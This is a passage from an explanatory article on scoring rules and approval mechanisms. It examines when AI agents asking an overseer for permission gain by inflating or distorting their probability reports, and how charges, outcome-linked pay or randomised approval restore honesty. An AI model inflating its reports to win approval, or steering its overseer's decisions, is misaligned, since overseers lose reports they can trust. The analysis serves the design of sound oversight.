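| Logistic, centre 0.7, width 0.1 | no | 0.580 | subtracts 0.045·q′(r), for reports below 1 |
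| Step at 0.7 | no | 0.700 | cannot, for reports of exactly 0.7 |

Whether a rule is affine therefore doesn't determine whether agents tell the truth. It doesn't determine whether the overseer can recover their beliefs either. Lovén and Tarkoma give the general correction, which comes from rearranging the condition for the best report:

p = r − γq′(r) / (βG″(r))

It applies to both straight and curved approval rules, provided that the rule has a slope at the report and the report lies strictly between 0 and 1. Each such report can come from only one belief. Information is lost where agents with different beliefs choose the same report, which happens at a jump, at certain corners of the rule or at an end of the scale.

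In practice, small errors can make the correction inaccurate. Under the steep logistic rule with a width of 0.02, an agent that believes 0.5 reports about 0.74. By the formula, reports of 0.74 and 0.75 come from beliefs of about 0.50 and 0.59. If the agent rounds its report to a whole percentage, the overseer can't tell apart beliefs that differ by several points. The overseer also has to know the stake ratio. If it thinks the ratio is 0.08 when it is 0.09, it will infer a belief of about 0.53 from the report of 0.74, rather than 0.50.

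Under the Brier score, the inflation γq′(r)/(2β) is the same for every report below 1 exactly when the approval rule is affine, meaning that q′ is constant. Anyone who uses the reports can then correct them by subtracting one published number. Under other scores, the inflation is uniform only if the rule's slope is proportional to the score's curvature, and an affine rule's slope usually isn't.

Whether a rule is affine also matters for the overseer's decisions. Under q(r) = r, an agent that believes 0.3 gets approval 34.5% of the time, and no rule that is a sloping straight line can reject every weak proposal and approve every strong one. Lovén and colleagues accordingly say that affine rules break strict properness and fail to screen. The usual emphasis on non-affine rules makes sense as a description of which rules an overseer would want, but sloping affine rules also make agents lie.

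### The affine term that is harmless

Straight lines do have a harmless role in the theory of scoring rules, which may be one reason why the word "affine" appears so often in these arguments. As noted earlier, a payment that depends only on the outcome doesn't change the best report, provided that the action goes ahead regardless. If the payment is k₀ after a failure and k₁ after a success, its expected value is

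k₀ + (k₁ − k₀)p

This is an affine function of the *belief*, so adding it to the generator G changes neither G's curvature nor the misreporting penalty D.

When q(r) = r and the stake ratio is 0.09, approval is worth 0.09r, an affine function of the *report*. A truthful agent reports r = p, so it expects the same amount from approval as from a bonus of 0.09 for success. But reporting a probability above p increases the approval payment without changing the expected bonus.

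The bonus and a payment for the report differ in how they change the tangent lines behind a proper score, one for each report. The bonus tilts every line and the curve G by the same amount, so each line still touches the curve. A payment for the report raises each line by its own amount without tilting it. The curve of truthful payoffs becomes G(p) + h(p), with slope G′(p) + h′(p), but the line for report p still has slope G′(p). Wherever h′(p) isn't zero, the line crosses the curve at p. Just to one side of p the line is above the curve, so an agent whose belief lies there does better by reporting p than by telling the truth.

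Frongillo and Kash prove that truthful payments must take this tangent form even if the curve has corners or the set of possible beliefs has gaps.

### Boutilier's self-interested expert

Boutilier had studied a more general form of the conflict, which isn't limited to yes-or-no approval. In his model, a decision maker asks an expert for a forecast and then picks the best of several decisions given that forecast. The expert gets a benefit b(d, x) that depends on the decision d and the outcome x. In his running example, a company's strategy officer asks a division head how likely demand for a new product is to be high, and funds development if the reported probability is above a certain level. The division head gains influence if the product is developed but loses some of it if the product fails.

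In place of an ordinary score, the officer uses a *compensation rule* C(r, x), a payment that depends on the forecast and the outcome. The expert's total payoff is

C(r, x) + b(π(r), x)

where π(r) is the decision that the policy selects after a forecast of r. This total, which Boutilier calls the net score, is itself a payment that depends on a report and an outcome. So it makes truth optimal exactly when it is a proper score. For a yes-or-no outcome, his characterisation is that a compensation rule is proper if and only if

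C(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r)(x − r) − b(π(r), x)

for some convex G, with a suitable tangent slope wherever G has a corner. It is strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex. In words, the compensation must be a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. Frongillo and Kash count this among several variants of Gneiting and Raftery's theorem that researchers derived for particular settings.

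Suppose, for example, that development is worth 1 to the division head if demand is high and −1 if it is low, and that abandoning the product is worth 0. She prefers development whenever she believes high demand is more likely than not, but the officer funds it only if her forecast is 0.7 or more. If she believes the probability of high demand is 0.6, development is worth 0.2 to her on average, so she would report at least 0.7 if she were not paid for accuracy.

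One of Boutilier's rules pays her the difference between what her favourite decision would have brought her, given her forecast, and what the actual decision brings her. For forecasts between 0.5 and 0.7, the officer abandons a product that she would like to see developed, so he pays her 1 if demand turns out high and charges her 1 if it turns out low. For other forecasts the two agree and he pays nothing. At a belief of 0.6 she now expects 0.2 whether she tells the truth or reports 0.7. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, since it removes the reason to lie without supplying a reason to be honest. Adding any strictly proper score would supply one. (Boutilier assumes that the officer observes demand even if the company abandons the product.)

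Truthfulness depends on subtracting the expert's actual benefit from her payment. It doesn't require paying her up to the level of her favourite decision. The extra payment ensures that she would rather take part than stay silent, whatever she thinks the officer would do without her forecast. Boutilier shows that a proper rule guarantees this exactly when G(p) is at least as high as her expected benefit from her favourite decision at every belief p.

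The overseer with a fixed score is a special case in which compensation can't be adjusted. C is the accuracy score βS, and the agent's benefit is γ if the overseer approves and 0 if it refuses. By Boutilier's condition, truth is optimal only if the sum of the score and the approval payment is itself a proper score. Since the accuracy score is already proper, the sum is proper only if the payment is constant, as the argument at the start showed. Boutilier concludes that a decision maker who ignores the expert's interest in the decision can't, in general, prevent misreporting. His formula also suggests a remedy, charging the agent for approval.

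His characterisation covers cases that the fixed-score result doesn't, because it allows the expert's benefit to depend on the outcome. For example, an agent might value approval only when the action succeeds. The overseer would then have to subtract γ after an approved success and nothing after an approved failure.

One of Boutilier's remarks is harder to reconcile with the slope argument. He considers a decision maker who chooses at random but is more likely to pick decisions with higher expected utility. With two decisions, this "softmax" policy gives the logistic rule. The expert's benefit then varies smoothly with the report, and Boutilier suggests that the decision maker can get truthful forecasts by making the score convex enough where the decision changes.

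Taken literally, this remark can't be right if the score ignores the expert's benefit. The logistic rule has a positive slope, and inflation equals that slope times γ/(βG″), so more curvature can shrink the inflation but never eliminate it. For an agent that believes 0.7, with the logistic rule centred at 0.7, a width of 0.1 and a stake ratio of 0.09, the best report is about 0.79 under the Brier score. With ten times the curvature, it is about 0.711. The remark holds if "truthful" means "close to truthful", which may be all that a decision maker needs.

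### Who proved the result, and how its wording changed

The 2026 papers credit different people for the classical result. Lovén and colleagues trace it to Leonard Savage and Mark Schervish. They describe that work as establishing that a strictly convex generator fully determines a strictly proper score, with the result about added payments as a corollary. Lovén and Tarkoma instead credit Boutilier, calling their lemma the special case of his characterisation with a fixed score and no compensation. They also point to work on decision markets, where traders' forecasts determine which action a company takes.

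The two attributions are compatible. The general theory of proper scores describes which payments make truthful reporting optimal, and the result about approval follows by taking one derivative. Boutilier added the expert who benefits from the decision and the exact compensation that would make her honest. He didn't state the fixed-score result as a separate theorem, and he had no reason to mention affine rules, because under his main policy the expert's benefit jumps when the decision changes. Lovén and Tarkoma don't claim that the classical part is new, but they present the thresholds for agents at flat points as their own refinement.

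Lovén and Tarkoma also changed their account of the result between versions. Their May 2026 abstract said that "any non-affine approval makes truthful reporting suboptimal" if the overseer can't detect the deviation. This is correct if it means that some agents will lie, since every non-affine rule is also non-constant, but wrong if it means that every agent will, because an agent at a flat point can stay honest. A reader could also easily infer, wrongly, that affine approval is safe.

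In the later version, Lovén and Tarkoma state the slope condition separately and say explicitly that a sloping affine rule moves every agent's best report. They also explain that the impossibility theorem holds whether or not the overseer can detect a lie. Detection affects only whether the overseer could respond to a lie, for instance by punishing the agent.

The May abstract ended by recommending sharp thresholds as "the calibration-preserving design". In these papers, a report is calibrated if it equals the agent's belief. A sharp threshold doesn't preserve calibration, because every agent with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 in the earlier example reports 0.7. The later version drops the phrase. Lovén and Tarkoma now write that no correction can recover the beliefs of agents who choose the same report, though the loss is harmless to an overseer who needs the reports only to decide which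 actions to approve.

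## What if the outcome is seen only when the action is approved?

So far the overseer has scored every report, even when it refused the action. In practice, a refused action often has no outcome to score the report against. If the overseer can score reports only for approved actions, the report also determines whether the agent is scored. This can make lying worthwhile even for an agent that places no value on approval.

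### A harmless constant becomes a stake

To separate this problem from the earlier one, suppose that approval itself is worth nothing to the agent (γ = 0). The overseer approves the action if the agent reports 0.7 or more. It pays the agent c − (r − x)², a constant minus the Brier penalty, after an approved action and nothing after a refusal. If the overseer could score every report, c would not affect the agent's choice of report, because the agent would receive c regardless.

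When c = 0, an agent that believes the action has a 0.9 chance of success and reports 0.9 gets approval and expects to lose 0.09. If it reports 0.6, the overseer refuses and the agent loses nothing. Every agent that is less than certain of success has the same reason to report a low number, so the overseer approves almost nothing.

With c = 1 the incentive is reversed. An agent that believes the probability is 0.5 earns nothing by reporting 0.5, but it expects to earn 1 − 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.71 by reporting 0.7.

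For other values of c, an agent with belief p that reports exactly 0.7 has an expected payoff of c − 0.49 + 0.4p. An agent whose belief is below the bar inflates its report when this payoff is positive. An agent whose belief is above the bar expects c − p(1 − p) from a truthful report, and prefers refusal when that is negative.

| Constant c | Beliefs that agents misreport | Beliefs that end in approval |
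|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 to 1, downwards | none short of certainty |
| 0.10 | 0.7 to 0.887, downwards | above 0.887 |
| 0.21 | none | 0.7 and above |
| 0.30 | 0.475 to 0.7, upwards | above 0.475 |
| 1 | everything below 0.7, upwards | all |

The agent now collects the constant only if the overseer approves, so the constant works as an approval stake. Any value the agent places on approval adds to this stake. An agent that values approval at 0.09 and faces c = 0.21 behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to approval and faces c = 0.30.

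At c = 0.21 the overseer approves the right actions, because an agent whose belief is exactly at the 0.7 bar expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and so breaks even. But agents below the bar still gain nothing by being honest. For example, an agent that believes the probability is 0.3 gets nothing whether it reports 0.3 or 0.6.

No other payment scheme can fix this while the bar stays in place. Suppose one agent believes 0.3 and another believes 0.5. If both tell the truth, the overseer refuses both and sees no outcome, so it can pay them only according to their reports. For truth to be the first agent's only best choice, a report of 0.3 must pay more than a report of 0.5. The second agent's case requires the reverse, so no scheme can make truth the only best choice for both.

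### Decision rules and decision markets

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved this kind of impossibility for a decision maker who chooses among several actions. An expert forecasts how likely each action is to succeed. A *decision rule* turns the forecasts into a choice, and the decision maker sees the outcome of the chosen action only. If the rule is deterministic, meaning that the forecasts fully determine the choice, no score makes the truth the expert's only best report. The expert can say anything about the other actions, as long as the choice stays the same.

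An unsuitable score can also give the expert a reason to influence which action is chosen. Suppose the decision maker picks the action with the highest forecast and applies the ordinary Brier penalty to that forecast. The expert believes that one action has a 0.5 chance of success and another a 0.1 chance. Her expected penalty is 0.25 if the decision maker tries the better action but only 0.09 if he tries the worse one, because its failure is easier to predict. So she does best to claim that the better action has a chance below 0.1.

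Othman and Sandholm's remedy for a single expert amounts to adding a bonus of 1 for success. Her expected score for an accurate forecast is then p², which rises with the chance of success, so she also wants the decision maker to choose the best action. This gives her a reason to be honest about the action he takes but leaves her indifferent between some reports about the other actions, a property Othman and Sandholm call quasi-strict properness. The payment with c = 0.21 has the same property in the approval example.

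The remedy fails in a *decision market*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. As in the prediction markets described earlier, traders are paid according to how much they improve a public forecast, but here each action has its own forecast. The decision maker acts on the final forecasts and cancels all bets on the actions he doesn't take. A trader therefore earns nothing for correcting an action's forecast unless the decision maker chooses that action.

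Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, retell Othman and Sandholm's example. The market puts the first action at 0.8 and the second at 0.3. A trader agrees about the first but believes that the second has a 0.75 chance. If she corrects the second forecast to 0.75, the decision maker still picks the first action and she earns nothing. If she exaggerates to 0.81, he picks the second. She then expects to earn (0.75 − 0.3)² − (0.81 − 0.75)², or about 0.20, and he has taken the worse action. (Chen and Kash print a gain of about 0.15, which these prices don't produce.)

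The lie also carries no risk for her, because she earns nothing if later traders push the choice back to the first action. A later trader with the same beliefs wouldn't gain by correcting the 0.81 either, since the correction would switch the choice to the first action, whose forecast needs no improvement. The market can therefore stay on the wrong action even when every trader knows the first one is better.

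A trader can also achieve this by understating the better option's chances. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but puts A at 70%, so she profits only if the manager hires A. She can make that happen by pushing the forecast for B below 70%.

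### Approving at random

An overseer that sometimes approves actions with low reports will see some of their outcomes. But randomness doesn't restore honesty if the payments stay the same. Suppose that the chance of approval follows the earlier logistic curve, with centre 0.7 and width 0.1, and that the overseer pays c − (r − x)² after approved actions only. The agent maximises

q(r) · [c − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²]

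The slope of this payoff at the truthful report is q′(p)[c − p(1 − p)]. A constant c can make this slope zero for at most two beliefs, such as 0.3 and 0.7 when c = 0.21. When c = 1, an agent that believes the probability is 0.5 does best by reporting about 0.89, which has an 87% chance of approval.

The overseer can correct for this by dividing the score by the probability of approval. When it approves after a report r, it pays S(r, x)/q(r), and when it refuses it pays nothing. An agent with belief p then expects

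q(r) · [p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)] / q(r) = p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)

This equals the expected score if the overseer saw every outcome. A low report makes the agent less likely to be scored, but any score it receives is proportionally larger. Truth is therefore again the only report that maximizes the expected score under any strictly proper S.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions he is unlikely to pick. But if every question has some chance of being marked, and he gives more weight to the ones he is less likely to pick, their expected grade is the same as if he had marked everything.

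The division is impossible where q(r) = 0. For decision markets, Chen and colleagues prove that every action must have a positive probability after every possible final forecast. Given such a rule, they can turn any strictly proper score into one that keeps traders honest, at least if the traders consider only the payment for their current forecast. They also show that every suitable score is built from a convex generator, with the part that depends on the outcome divided by the probability of the action taken.

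The condition for a single expert is slightly weaker. In Chen and Kash's characterisation, truthful payoffs must again form a convex curve, and the curve must be flat in the direction of any action the decision maker is certain not to take. The approval payment with c = 0.21 meets both conditions. Its curve of truthful payoffs is zero up to a belief of 0.7 and then rises as p² − p + 0.21. The curve is convex, so truthful reporting is optimal, but on the flat stretch other reports do equally well. A strictly convex curve can be flat at one point at most, so a strictly proper scheme can leave at most one report with no chance of approval.

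One such scheme has a simple form. The overseer approves with probability q(r) = r, then pays 2 − r after a success and −r after a failure. The agent expects

r · [p(2 − r) − (1 − p)r] = 2pr − r² = p² − (r − p)²

which is highest at r = p. Only a report of 0 rules out approval entirely. The scheme is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success, all divided by r, and the payments never exceed 2 in size. Its weakness is the approval rule, because it lets through half of the actions that have a 0.5 chance of success.

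With a single expert, it is therefore nearly necessary to give every action a positive probability. In a market, that isn't sufficient if the score is suited only to a single expert. Chen and Kash give an example with two actions, where the decision maker picks each with probability proportional to its forecast. One score is strictly proper for a single expert under this rule. Yet if the market stands at 0.8 and 0.7, and the next trader agrees with both numbers, she does best to change both to 0.75. She gains only 0.005, but the decision maker can no longer tell from the forecasts which action is better. Dividing an ordinary score by the action's probability avoids the problem, because a trader's expected score for her forecast then doesn't depend on which action the market's final forecast favours.

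### What the correction costs

An overseer that wants to screen actions will keep the chance of approving doubtful ones small. Suppose it approves every report of 0.7 or more and 2% of lower reports. It never needs to refuse a high report, since a refusal has no outcome for the agent to predict. But when it approves an action with a low report, it must multiply the score by 50. An agent that believes and reports 0.5 still loses 0.25 on average, but it loses nothing 98% of the time and 12.5 the other 2%.

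Of every thousand proposals below the bar, about twenty go ahead. The overseer could cut this to one by approving with probability 0.001, but the multiplier would rise to 1,000 and the occasional loss to 250. Chen and colleagues prove that in a decision market the organiser's worst-case loss has no limit if the probability of some action can be arbitrarily close to zero. The expected payment to traders doesn't depend on the decision rule, so a risk-neutral organiser should choose the preferred action as often as its worst-case budget allows. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that could shift the risk from a risk-averse organiser to a risk-neutral third party.

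The agent must also be risk-neutral. An agent that dislikes a small chance of losing 12.5 has a new reason to report 0.7, where the multiplier falls to 1. Training a model on such scores raises a related difficulty, because most low reports would receive no score and a few would receive very large ones. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) provide some evidence that agents can learn from such scores. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, they used strictly proper decision scores to train simulated agents on a contextual bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses an action to suit the circumstances and observes only that action's result.

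An overseer of AI agents must sometimes allow an action even after learning that it will probably fail, which may be a bigger drawback than the money spent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2014 article that a commitment to do this may not be credible. The agent must believe that the overseer will occasionally run a bad proposal, which is hard to believe when the action could delete a company's records. Random approval is easier to accept where mistakes are minor and reversible.

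To avoid randomness, the same article proposes that the decision maker ask a single expert which action to take and pay her, for example, a share of the profit. She then wants the most profitable action, so he can follow her advice every time. He gives up honest probabilities for the actions she doesn't recommend, and the method works only with a single expert.

### The agent's own stake is still there

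Dividing by the approval probability corrects the score, but it doesn't touch what the agent gains from approval itself. If approval is worth γ, the agent's expected payoff becomes

β · [G(p) − D(p, r)] + γ · q(r)

This is the same payoff as when the overseer scores every report, so the earlier results about inflation all still hold. Under the scheme with q(r) = r, an agent with a stake ratio of 0.09 maximises 2pr − r² + 0.09r, so it again reports p + 0.045. Under the logistic rule with the corrected Brier score, an agent that believes 0.5 also reports about 0.58, as before.

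Chen and colleagues assume that experts have no such stakes and care about the decision only because it affects their scores. They contrast this with Boutilier's expert, who has a stake in the decision but forecasts an event that the decision can't influence. An AI agent that asks for permission can have a stake in the decision and also forecast an event that the decision influences, and each problem needs its own remedy.

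The classical result on approval payments and Chen and colleagues' theorem are better treated separately because they permit different approval rules, although Lovén and Tarkoma write that the first covers the case treated by the second. When the score is fixed, outcomes are always visible and the agent has a stake in approval, only a constant rule keeps every agent honest at every stake. With missing outcomes and no stake, the logistic rule is acceptable once the overseer adjusts the score. An overseer that refuses everything is following a constant rule, so a stake in approval gives the agent no reason to lie. But if refused actions have no visible outcomes, the overseer can never score a report, and the agent has no reason to tell the truth either.

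### When the report changes the event

In both problems, the agent's report doesn't affect the chance that the action will succeed once approved. In other cases, a report can change the outcome's probability. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure. This possibility was excluded from scoring theory from the start. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy's 1956 assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

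Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes *performative*. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that strictly proper scores can reward an expert for manipulating the world through a forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the problem more generally. It treats the expert's belief as a function f(r) of the report r, and counts a report as honest if it is a *fixed point*, r = f(r), meaning that the expert still believes the forecast after making it.

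Suppose that a project has a 0.7 chance of success if an agent reports 0.7, and that each extra point on the report adds a fifth of a point to the chance, perhaps because colleagues work harder on projects that look promising. The honest report is 0.7, with an expected Brier loss of 0.21. But the agent does best to report about 0.767. The true chance rises only to 0.713, so the report is now too high by 0.053, yet the expected loss falls to 0.207. Moving the chance away from one half makes the outcome easier to predict, and near the honest report this gain outweighs the small penalty for inaccuracy. When the chance responds to the report along a straight line of slope α, the gap at an interior optimum is

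r − f(r) = α(r − ½)

The agent has no stake in the project here, and the overseer sees every outcome. Only the accuracy score gives the agent an incentive to misreport, and that incentive lowers reports that are already below one half.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there are situations where exactly one report is honest and some other report scores better. Under fairly mild smoothness conditions on a randomly drawn f, a best report that isn't at the edge of the scale is almost never honest. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

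There may also be several honest reports. In their bank example, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each prove correct if published. But under the Brier score, the forecaster's expected loss is lowest if it announces a run with certainty, which brings the actual chance to 94.6%. This forecast scores better on average than an honest 10%, but the bank probably fails.

Oesterheld and colleagues treat decision markets as a case of performative prediction, because the forecasts influence which action the decision maker takes and therefore what happens. But a decision maker controls how forecasts affect the decision, so he can randomise his choice and reweight the scores. The newspaper that publishes the bank forecast can't control how depositors respond to it.

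Another option is to change the score. For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that bring the best report as close to honesty as desired, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. These scores must penalize errors very unevenly. A small error near two thirds can be penalized vastly more than the same error near one half, and the unevenness grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty.

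Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. In repeated risk minimisation, each new forecast is the best one for the chances that the previous forecast produced. For the project, a first report of 0.5 leads to a chance of 0.66, so the next report is 0.66. That leads to 0.692, then 0.698, and the reports settle at the honest 0.7. In the bank example, the same procedure ends at 10% if the first forecast is below 60% and at 90% if it is above. Both final forecasts are honest, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

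## Can the payments be changed so that honesty is optimal again?

As long as the accuracy score stays fixed, only an approval rule that ignores the report keeps every agent honest. An overseer that can also change what the agent earns can take back the value of approval, tie that value to the outcome, give the forecasting to someone who gains nothing from approval, make forecasters compete, or punish inflated reports afterwards.

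One example can be used to test all the changes. The overseer gains 0.6 if an approved action succeeds, loses 0.4 if it fails, and gets nothing if the action is refused. Approving an action that succeeds with probability p is therefore worth p − 0.4 to the overseer, which breaks even at p = 0.4. The agent earns a Brier score with an accuracy weight of 1, so all its payments are in units of that score, and approval is worth 0.09 to it. Except where noted, the overseer also learns how refused actions would have turned out.

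If the overseer sets the bar at 0.4 and changes nothing else, agents with beliefs as low as 0.1 report 0.4. An overseer that only wants to approve the right actions can instead set the bar at 0.7, since, as before, only agents with beliefs above 0.4 then gain by inflating their reports. But the reports stay inflated, which matters if anyone else uses them. Lovén and Tarkoma's examples are a clinician who reads a triage score and an insurer that bases a premium on the reported probability.

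### A charge for approval

The overseer can deduct 0.09 from the agent's pay whenever it approves an action, which cancels the 0.09 the agent gains from approval. An agent that believes the probability is 0.35 but reports 0.4 then loses 0.0025 in accuracy score and gains nothing, so it does better to report 0.35. The overseer can set the bar at the break-even probability and treat every report as the agent's actual belief.

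Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every payment scheme that makes truth optimal contains such a charge. Let t(r, x) be what the overseer pays after report r and outcome x. The agent expects

p · t(r, 1) + (1 − p) · t(r, 0) + γq(r)

Like any expected score, this is a straight line in p for a fixed report, so truth is optimal exactly when the lines are tangents to some convex curve Ψ. Subtracting the value of approval leaves the overseer's payment:

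t(r, x) = Ψ(r) + Ψ′(r)(x − r) − γq(r)

This payment is a proper score minus the value of approval, which is Boutilier's compensation rule for an agent that values approval at a fixed γ. The overseer can choose any approval rule and any convex Ψ independently. The Brier score makes honesty optimal if the overseer subtracts the value of approval from it, but replacing the Brier score with another score doesn't help without that subtraction.

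The agent doesn't even need to know the bar. Boutilier points out that a decision maker can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever the decision is worth to the expert, as long as the expert can check afterwards which decision was made. An agent that is free to stay silent may also need a fixed payment. With the deduction, an agent with a belief of 0.5 expects a total of −0.25 if it reports, but it might get approval without any deduction if it stays silent. Adding 0.34 to every payment makes reporting worthwhile at every belief.

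The charge makes the reports honest, but it usually doesn't improve the decisions. With a charge and a bar at 0.4, the overseer approves the same agents as it would with no charge and a bar at 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma prove this equivalence for stake ratios up to the cost of reporting 1 with the break-even belief (a cost of 0.36 here). Above that ratio, the charge also improves decisions. At a stake of 0.5, an agent that believes 0.3 would lose only 0.49 by reporting 1, so even a bar at 1 wouldn't keep it from getting approved, but a charge of 0.5 would.

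It is less clear how to charge a trained model for approval. If a designer has added a bonus for approval to the training reward, the charge just cancels the bonus, and it would be simpler to leave the bonus out. If the agent values approval because it earns a reward for each successful task, approval is worth more to an agent that expects to succeed. An exact charge would then take back the reward after every success, so training would no longer reward the model for doing the task well.

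An overseer may have no way to charge an agent once training is over. Lovén and Tarkoma note that an agent with no budget, whose reward was fixed by its training, can't pay such a charge. An overseer could record deductions against a deployed model, but they would change its behaviour only if somebody used them in later training.

### Charging when the stake is uncertain

If the overseer charges the wrong amount for approval, the agent still gains or loses the difference when approved, so it can still have a reason to misreport. Suppose the overseer knows only that approval is worth between 0.07 and 0.11 to the agent, and charges 0.09. If the true value is 0.11, the agent gains 0.02 from approval after the charge. Agents with beliefs up to √0.02, or about 0.14, below the bar of 0.4 then inflate their reports, so the overseer approves agents with beliefs as low as 0.26. If the true value is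 0.07, the agent loses 0.02 from approval, and agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.54 report just under 0.4 to avoid it.

Boutilier derives bounds on how much the expert can gain by lying, for any number of decisions and outcomes. Suppose the decision maker knows, for each combination of decision and outcome, an interval of width δ that contains the value the expert attaches to it. If he bases the compensation on any values inside those intervals, she can gain at most 2δ. If he uses the same point in every interval, such as the midpoint, she can gain at most δ.

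Limiting how much an agent can gain by lying also limits how far its report can be from its belief, because larger lies lose more accuracy score. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no event, the difference is at most √(2δ), or √δ if the decision maker uses midpoints. With δ = 0.04, these limits are about 0.28 and 0.2. The actual difference in the example is smaller, at 0.14, because only the value of approval is uncertain and the value of refusal is known.

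The largest lie grows with the square root of the overseer's uncertainty, so the overseer must cut its uncertainty to a quarter to halve that lie. The effect on its decisions is milder, since agents lie only near the bar, where a wrong decision does the overseer little harm. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an overseer that undercharges by 0.02 loses an average of 0.01 per proposal. With the bar at 0.4 and no charge, it would lose 0.045.

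Boutilier suggests giving the score more curvature near the points where the decision changes, because lies elsewhere do no harm. If the curvature around 0.4 were 20 instead of 2, the undercharged agents would start inflating their reports at a belief of about 0.355 instead of 0.26. But more curvature can raise the expected payments, and he leaves the trade-off between better decisions and lower payments as a design problem.

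An overseer that is unsure of the stake and needs only good decisions does better with no charge and a bar at 0.7. Suppose the overseer assumed approval was worth 0.09. If it is actually worth 0.11, agents inflate from a belief of 0.37 upwards, and if it is worth 0.07, they inflate from 0.44. The cutoff moves by less than 0.04, compared with 0.14 under the charge. It moves less because agents near the cutoff have to exaggerate by about 0.3 to reach the bar, and at that distance a slightly larger lie raises the accuracy penalty noticeably. Under the charge, the lies start from zero, where a slightly larger lie barely changes the penalty.

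### Paying the agent for the outcome

The conflict also disappears if the agent wants approval exactly when the overseer wants to give it. Suppose approval has no other value to the agent, and the overseer pays the agent 0.6 after an approved success, charges it 0.4 after an approved failure and pays nothing after a refusal. With the approval bar at 0.4, an agent that believes the probability of success is p expects to earn p − 0.4 if it reports 0.4 or more, and nothing otherwise. An agent that believes the probability is 0.3 would expect to lose 0.1 by getting approval, so it has no reason to inflate its report.

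The truthful agent's expected payoff is zero up to a belief of 0.4 and then rises in a straight line. This curve is convex, so the payments form a proper score, even though they depend on the decision. They aren't strictly proper, because an agent that believes 0.9 expects a payoff of 0.5 whether it reports 0.9 or 0.41. Adding a Brier score with any positive weight makes the truthful report the only optimal one.

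Boutilier reaches the same conclusion for experts in general. A decision maker doesn't need to compensate an expert if he always makes the decision she would have made with the same forecast. A lie then makes her worse off unless it leaves the decision unchanged. Boutilier therefore recommends looking for experts whose interests match the decision maker's, or who have little at stake in the decision.

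The overseer can also correct a stake the agent already has. If approval is worth 0.09 to the agent whether the action succeeds or fails, a fine of 0.15 for each approved failure leaves it with 0.09 after a success and −0.06 after a failure. These are the overseer's own gains and losses multiplied by 0.15, so the agent also breaks even at a success probability of 0.4. This scheme fits Lovén and Tarkoma's formula, with the charge included in a different proper score.

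A fine of 0.12 would be too small to make honesty optimal for every agent. It would move the agent's break-even point to 0.25. The Brier score would deter some agents with beliefs between 0.25 and 0.4 from inflating their reports, but those with beliefs above about 0.31 would still inflate to the bar.

Whether the agent exaggerates also depends on the approval rule. With matched payments and a sharp bar at 0.4, it has no reason to exaggerate, because the overseer makes the decision that both of them prefer. If the overseer instead approves with a probability q(r) that rises with the report r, an agent with belief p expects (p − 0.4)q(r) from the matched payments. An agent that believes 0.6 then wants the highest chance of approval it can get, so without a Brier score it reports 1.

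Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study a more general version of this approach. An expert recommends one of several actions and predicts what will happen. The principal follows the recommendation, sees the outcome of that action only, and pays the expert, who has no other stake in the decision. They prove that for the expert to recommend the best action and predict honestly, the payment must either rise linearly with the utility the principal obtains or stay constant. Such a payment can make it strictly optimal to report the action's expected utility honestly, but it can't do this for any other feature of the action's possible outcomes.

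To see why, suppose that two actions have the same expected utility, but the expert would earn more by recommending the first and predicting honestly, perhaps because its outcome is easier to predict. If the second action became slightly better, he would still recommend the first, even though it would now be the worse choice. An honest expert's earnings can therefore depend only on the expected utility of the action he recommends. The Brier score does not meet this requirement, which is why the expert in Othman and Sandholm's example steers the decision maker towards the worse action.

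Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret the payments that make honesty optimal as shares in the principal's project. Each share pays the principal's utility, and the price of the next share rises as the expert buys more. He keeps buying until the next share costs more than he expects it to pay, so the number he buys reveals the utility he expects. Owning shares also gives him a reason to recommend the best action.

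In one such scheme, an agent that reports an expected utility of m buys m shares for m²/2. An agent that believes 0.5 expects the action to bring the overseer 0.1. If it reports this honestly, it gains 0.055 after a success and loses 0.045 after a failure, for an average gain of 0.005. If it instead reports a belief of 0.7, it must buy 0.3 shares for 0.045 and expects to get back only 0.03.

For approval, this works better than the theorem might suggest. An approved action can only succeed or fail, so its expected utility reveals its probability of success. An expected utility of 0.1, for example, means a probability of 0.5. The overseer can therefore keep the bar at 0.4 and give the agent a strict incentive to be honest about every approved action, without knowing how refused actions would have turned out. It still can't give a strict incentive for honesty about refused actions. The limit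 matters more when there are more than two outcomes. If an action could succeed, fail harmlessly or delete a company's records, its expected utility wouldn't reveal the probability of the deletion.

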